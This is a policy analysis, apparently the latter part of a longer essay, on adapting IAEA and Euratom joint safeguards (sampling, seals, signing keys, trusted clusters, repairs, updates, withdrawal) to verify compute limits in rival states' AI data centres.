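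Sampling would not detect a weakness built into every device, because the laboratory compares each device with a reference copy that would have the same weakness. Ordinary testing may also miss it. Tolk warns of "hidden switches", which make equipment behave correctly in tests and falsely in use.

The inspectorates have to take their samples before monitoring starts. Tolk rules out randomly selecting equipment that has already measured a sensitive item, and an operator would similarly refuse to send a foreign laboratory a device that had copied its traffic.

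Examination often destroys a device, so if each inspectorate takes 45, the partners have to buy 290 to have 200 left. Each inspectorate's chance of drawing at least one altered device then falls to 82 per cent, because the same ten are among 290 devices. Buying spares as well would lower it further. The outside inspectorate cannot make up for this by relying on the home inspectorate's laboratory, which might conceal what it finds.

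### Separate vulnerability assessments

The IAEA assesses a shared instrument a second time to cover how the partners will use it. For the data centre, the two inspectorates and the host state should each do their own assessment, as Tolk recommends for every party to an inspection agreement.

An inspectorate wants authentication, while the host wants *certification*, or assurance that the device does not leak secrets. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) explain that the hardware and the software each need both authentication and certification.

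If the host's engineers find a way to blind the device, the host has a reason to hide it from its rival and might save it for later. Using the same design in both states' data centres would discourage this, because the rival might find the same flaw and use it too. But a state that cares more about its own freedom than about its rival's compliance could still keep the flaw secret.

While they were still adversaries, the United States and the Soviet Union held Joint Verification Experiments, in which each side's experts assessed how the other measured a nuclear explosion. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the success of these experiments for the ratification in December 1990 of a treaty that limited the power of nuclear tests.

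### Seals and signing keys

In a nuclear plant, shared equipment stays under IAEA seals or common seals. In the data centre, each inspectorate should attach its own seal to every device, for a total of 400 seals on 200 devices. They should do this as soon as they have taken samples, because someone could alter a device left unsealed overnight, even if the laboratory clears the sampled ones.

Checking every seal, at three minutes a device, would take each inspectorate ten hours. Checking a random 45 on each visit would take a little over two hours and again give it a 93 per cent chance of including at least one of ten opened devices.

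The inspectorates also need cameras on the racks and control of the doors, to keep anyone from bypassing a device. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates joint monitoring of the entrances as highly feasible within two years, because the fences and cameras that data centres already have would probably be enough.

Each device signs its hashes with its own private key, as the IAEA's camera signs its pictures. Each inspectorate should record all 200 public keys at installation and issue its own certificates to guard against false ones.

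If a device's maker has rigged its random-number generator, the maker can guess the private key the device creates. To guard against this, each inspectorate could enter its own secret random number, which the device would combine with one it generates itself. The maker would then need all three numbers to reconstruct the key.

### Releasing answers instead of data

The nuclear rule that an operator must make its declaration before seeing a measurement also works well for a data centre. The operator declares its computing jobs before the inspectorates choose which hashes to check.

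In a nuclear plant, however, inspectors eventually see the measurement, whereas here they must not see the data, which could include a model worth billions. Baker and colleagues suggest a *trusted cluster*, a small set of computers that serves the same purpose as a neutral data centre. The inspectorate supplies and runs the computers, which output only a yes or a no. People whom the host trusts control the room, block radio signals and search staff as they leave.

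An inspectorate that receives 1,000 one-bit answers a month would need more than 600 million years to extract a one-terabyte model. But 1,000 bits are enough for three 256-bit encryption keys, and each answer to a badly chosen question could reveal one bit of a key. The host therefore has to approve the checking program as well as count the answers. The drawback is that an operator who knows the tests can prepare for them.

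Hashes can also leak information. If the rival suspects that the operator is training on a particular public text, it can hash that text and look for a match. The device can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each block before hashing it. It gives that number only to the operator, who later submits it with the data. The device should also send the same number of hashes every hour, using dummy hashes if necessary, so that nobody can tell how busy the data centre is.

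Sometimes a yes-or-no answer will not settle a dispute. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an inspector could view detailed records under supervision and leave with only what they can remember. That is a reasonable last resort, though an inspector who is a skilled engineer could remember a valuable design idea.

### Repairs

The IAEA's partners may not open shared equipment unless the IAEA is present. If each of the 200 devices fails once in ten years on average, the data centre will have 20 failures a year. Both inspectorates would have to attend each repair, for a total of 40 visits a year.

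The operator could not keep using a rack while waiting. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which operators switch off hardware that inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors confirm that it stays off. If each chip earns €2 an hour, a rack that is off for three days costs the operator about €9,200.

Sealed spares on site would reduce this. The inspectorates would record each spare's public key in advance. When a device failed, the operator's technician would replace it with a spare within four hours in front of a camera, at a cost of about €500 in lost computing. Both inspectorates would check the new device and the old one on their next monthly visit. Swedish regulators have proposed something similar for spent fuel, with plant employees attaching the seals.

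The inspectorates still cannot adopt the European rule of "one job, one person", because if the home inspectorate serviced a device alone, the rival would have to trust inspectors who are friendly to the host.

### Updates

The IAEA approves and installs every software update on equipment it shares with Euratom. At the data centre, neither inspectorate could allow the other to do this, so the device should accept an update only if both inspectorates and the host state have signed it. The host state's signature is needed because new software could turn a monitor into a spying device.

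The chip's designer can normally sign updates too. Baker and colleagues note that the partners would have to revoke the designer's key. Each party can then compare the installed software with its own trusted copy. Tolk says this is often possible without opening the housing.

Requiring three signatures also gives each party a veto. If the host refuses to sign an urgent security fix, the devices stay vulnerable. The joint-use arrangement could set a deadline of, say, 21 days, after which an inspectorate may treat the affected racks as unmonitored. The operator would then have to switch them off, which gives the host a reason to sign. An inspectorate could abuse this rule by inventing urgent flaws, so a technical panel would first have to confirm that a flaw is real and urgent.

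### When a party withdraws

The United Kingdom's exit from Euratom showed that partners should agree in advance what happens to ownership, passwords and old records if one of them leaves. That exit was friendly, but the data centre's host might give notice that it is leaving because it intends to break the limit.

If the rival's inspectorate leaves, the home inspectorate can cancel the rival's certificates and carry on. If the host leaves, the inspectorates should erase the signing keys and remove the devices, or at least make sure nobody can use them to sign false records. The inspectorates keep their hashes, but the operator holds the matching data, so the trusted cluster should keep an encrypted copy of any disputed data, which it can decrypt only with keys from both sides.

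None of this stops the host from using its chips afterwards. With all 12,800, it could reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, raises the related worry that a country might join, build up chip production and then withdraw. A long notice period with the devices still running would give the rival time to respond, but only if the host honours it.

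### 200 shared devices or 400 separate ones

Each inspectorate could instead install its own device on every rack. The outside inspectorate would trust its own supplier, but the host would want 45 of that inspectorate's devices examined for hidden transmitters. The table uses assumed costs of €10,000 per device and €20,000 per examination, and excludes development and spares.

| | 200 shared | 400 separate |
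|---|---|---|
| Devices to buy, including those examined | 290 | 445 |
| Cost of devices | €2.90 million | €4.45 million |
| Cost of examinations | €1.80 million | €0.90 million |
| Total | €4.70 million | €5.35 million |
| Inspector visits a year if inspectors attend every repair | 40 | 40 |
| Devices to alter in order to hide one rack from both | 1 | 2 |

Sharing equipment cuts costs by only 12 per cent. It doesn't reduce the number of repair visits, because 400 separate devices would have twice as many failures in total, but only one inspectorate would have to attend each one. Separate devices are cheaper overall if each costs less than about €5,800. Rivals would therefore gain much less from sharing than the IAEA and Euratom do.

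Separate devices also suit their relationship better. Neither inspectorate would need the other's device to reach an independent conclusion. A passive splitter in the optical cable could send 10 per cent of the light to each device and leave 80 per cent for the operator. The two sides would first have to agree on a common random selection of blocks, so that both devices computed hashes of the same data. If the hashes differed, the operator could submit the original data to show which device was wrong.

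The gateway by Cankaya and colleagues applies this principle at the edge of a data centre, which avoids having to prove to both sides that a chip is free of hidden changes. The gateway still needs seals, because the outside inspectorate's device sits in the host's building for years. A device on the cable also cannot detect data leaving by other routes, such as radio signals or changes in power use.

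The two sides can compromise where space or cost rules out two full devices. Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, propose a warhead monitor in which the host supplies the hardware that processes secret data and the inspectors supply the program it runs. Each side also supplies its own unit for receiving the result. The inspectors must still make sure that the host's hardware runs their program faithfully.

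### Objections to the nuclear analogy

The IAEA and Euratom are not rivals, so their experience may not tell us much about the United States and China. Argentina and Brazil are a closer case. In a declaration published by the United Nations, the two countries say that the agreement creating their joint inspectorate, ABACC, made it possible to "overcome mutual distrust". According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, ABACC and the IAEA have to preserve technological secrets as they work together. Peixoto (2010), in *Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, describes how they also plan equipment together and share its cost. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries, of which ABACC owns 47.

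That example helps, but the declaration is the two governments' own account, and better relations may have made the cameras possible as much as the cameras improved relations. The objection still applies to sharing inspectors' work, but it is weaker against the equipment rules, which are already designed for a hostile state.

Another objection is that inspectors can weigh nuclear material, whereas computation leaves little physical trace. The Finnish repository is a partial answer, since once Posiva has buried a canister, inspectors depend on records from before the burial, much as AI inspectors would depend on hashes. Computation even has an advantage, because a trusted computer can repeat a recorded job, sometimes exactly, while every weighing has some error.

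But hidden chips leave no record to repeat. A registry of chips would help, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares one to nuclear material accounting. It also describes how to check a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server. A reply within one millisecond means the chip is no more than 150 km from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. The timing check works only for chips that inspectors already know about, so it doesn't answer the objection about hidden ones.

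Operators and armed forces will also worry that monitoring could expose secrets. The problem is harder for warhead inspectors, and MacArthur and colleagues address it by revealing only whether a measurement exceeds an agreed threshold. Amodo, the hardware company building a pilot system, favours checking a few narrow claims while withholding models and customer data. These methods could probably satisfy many commercial operators if independent attackers fail to break them.

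They are less likely to satisfy a defence ministry. Finch and colleagues recommend introducing shared equipment first where the data are not sensitive, and a military data centre's data would be highly sensitive. France keeps its defence material outside Euratom's inspections, and states would probably demand a similar exemption for military computing. The objection still holds for military sites, because a government could move forbidden training into an exempt building.

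Chips and software also change much faster than nuclear plants. If the operator replaces its racks every four years, 50 of the 200 will be new each year. Suppose a new type of network connection appears every two years and the parties take one year to approve a monitor for it. The newest racks would then lack an approved monitor half the time. The partners could standardise the connection between rack and monitor, or require approval before the operator installs new racks. Either would slow the operator down. This is a serious drawback, but monitoring is still possible, especially with devices outside the chip.

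The last objection, that no treaty gives inspectors any rights in AI data centres, is entirely correct. Euratom's inspectors can enter a plant because the law entitles them to. Recent diplomacy between the United States and China has been far more modest. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that in September 2026 the United States proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents but kept chip export controls out of the discussion. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side explained how this would work.

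Technical work can still start before a treaty takes effect, as it did when the Soviet and American experts tested their methods before ratification. A small test could use ten racks, publicly available models and devices built by both sides. Because it would expose no secrets, the two governments could probably arrange it through a contract between research institutes.
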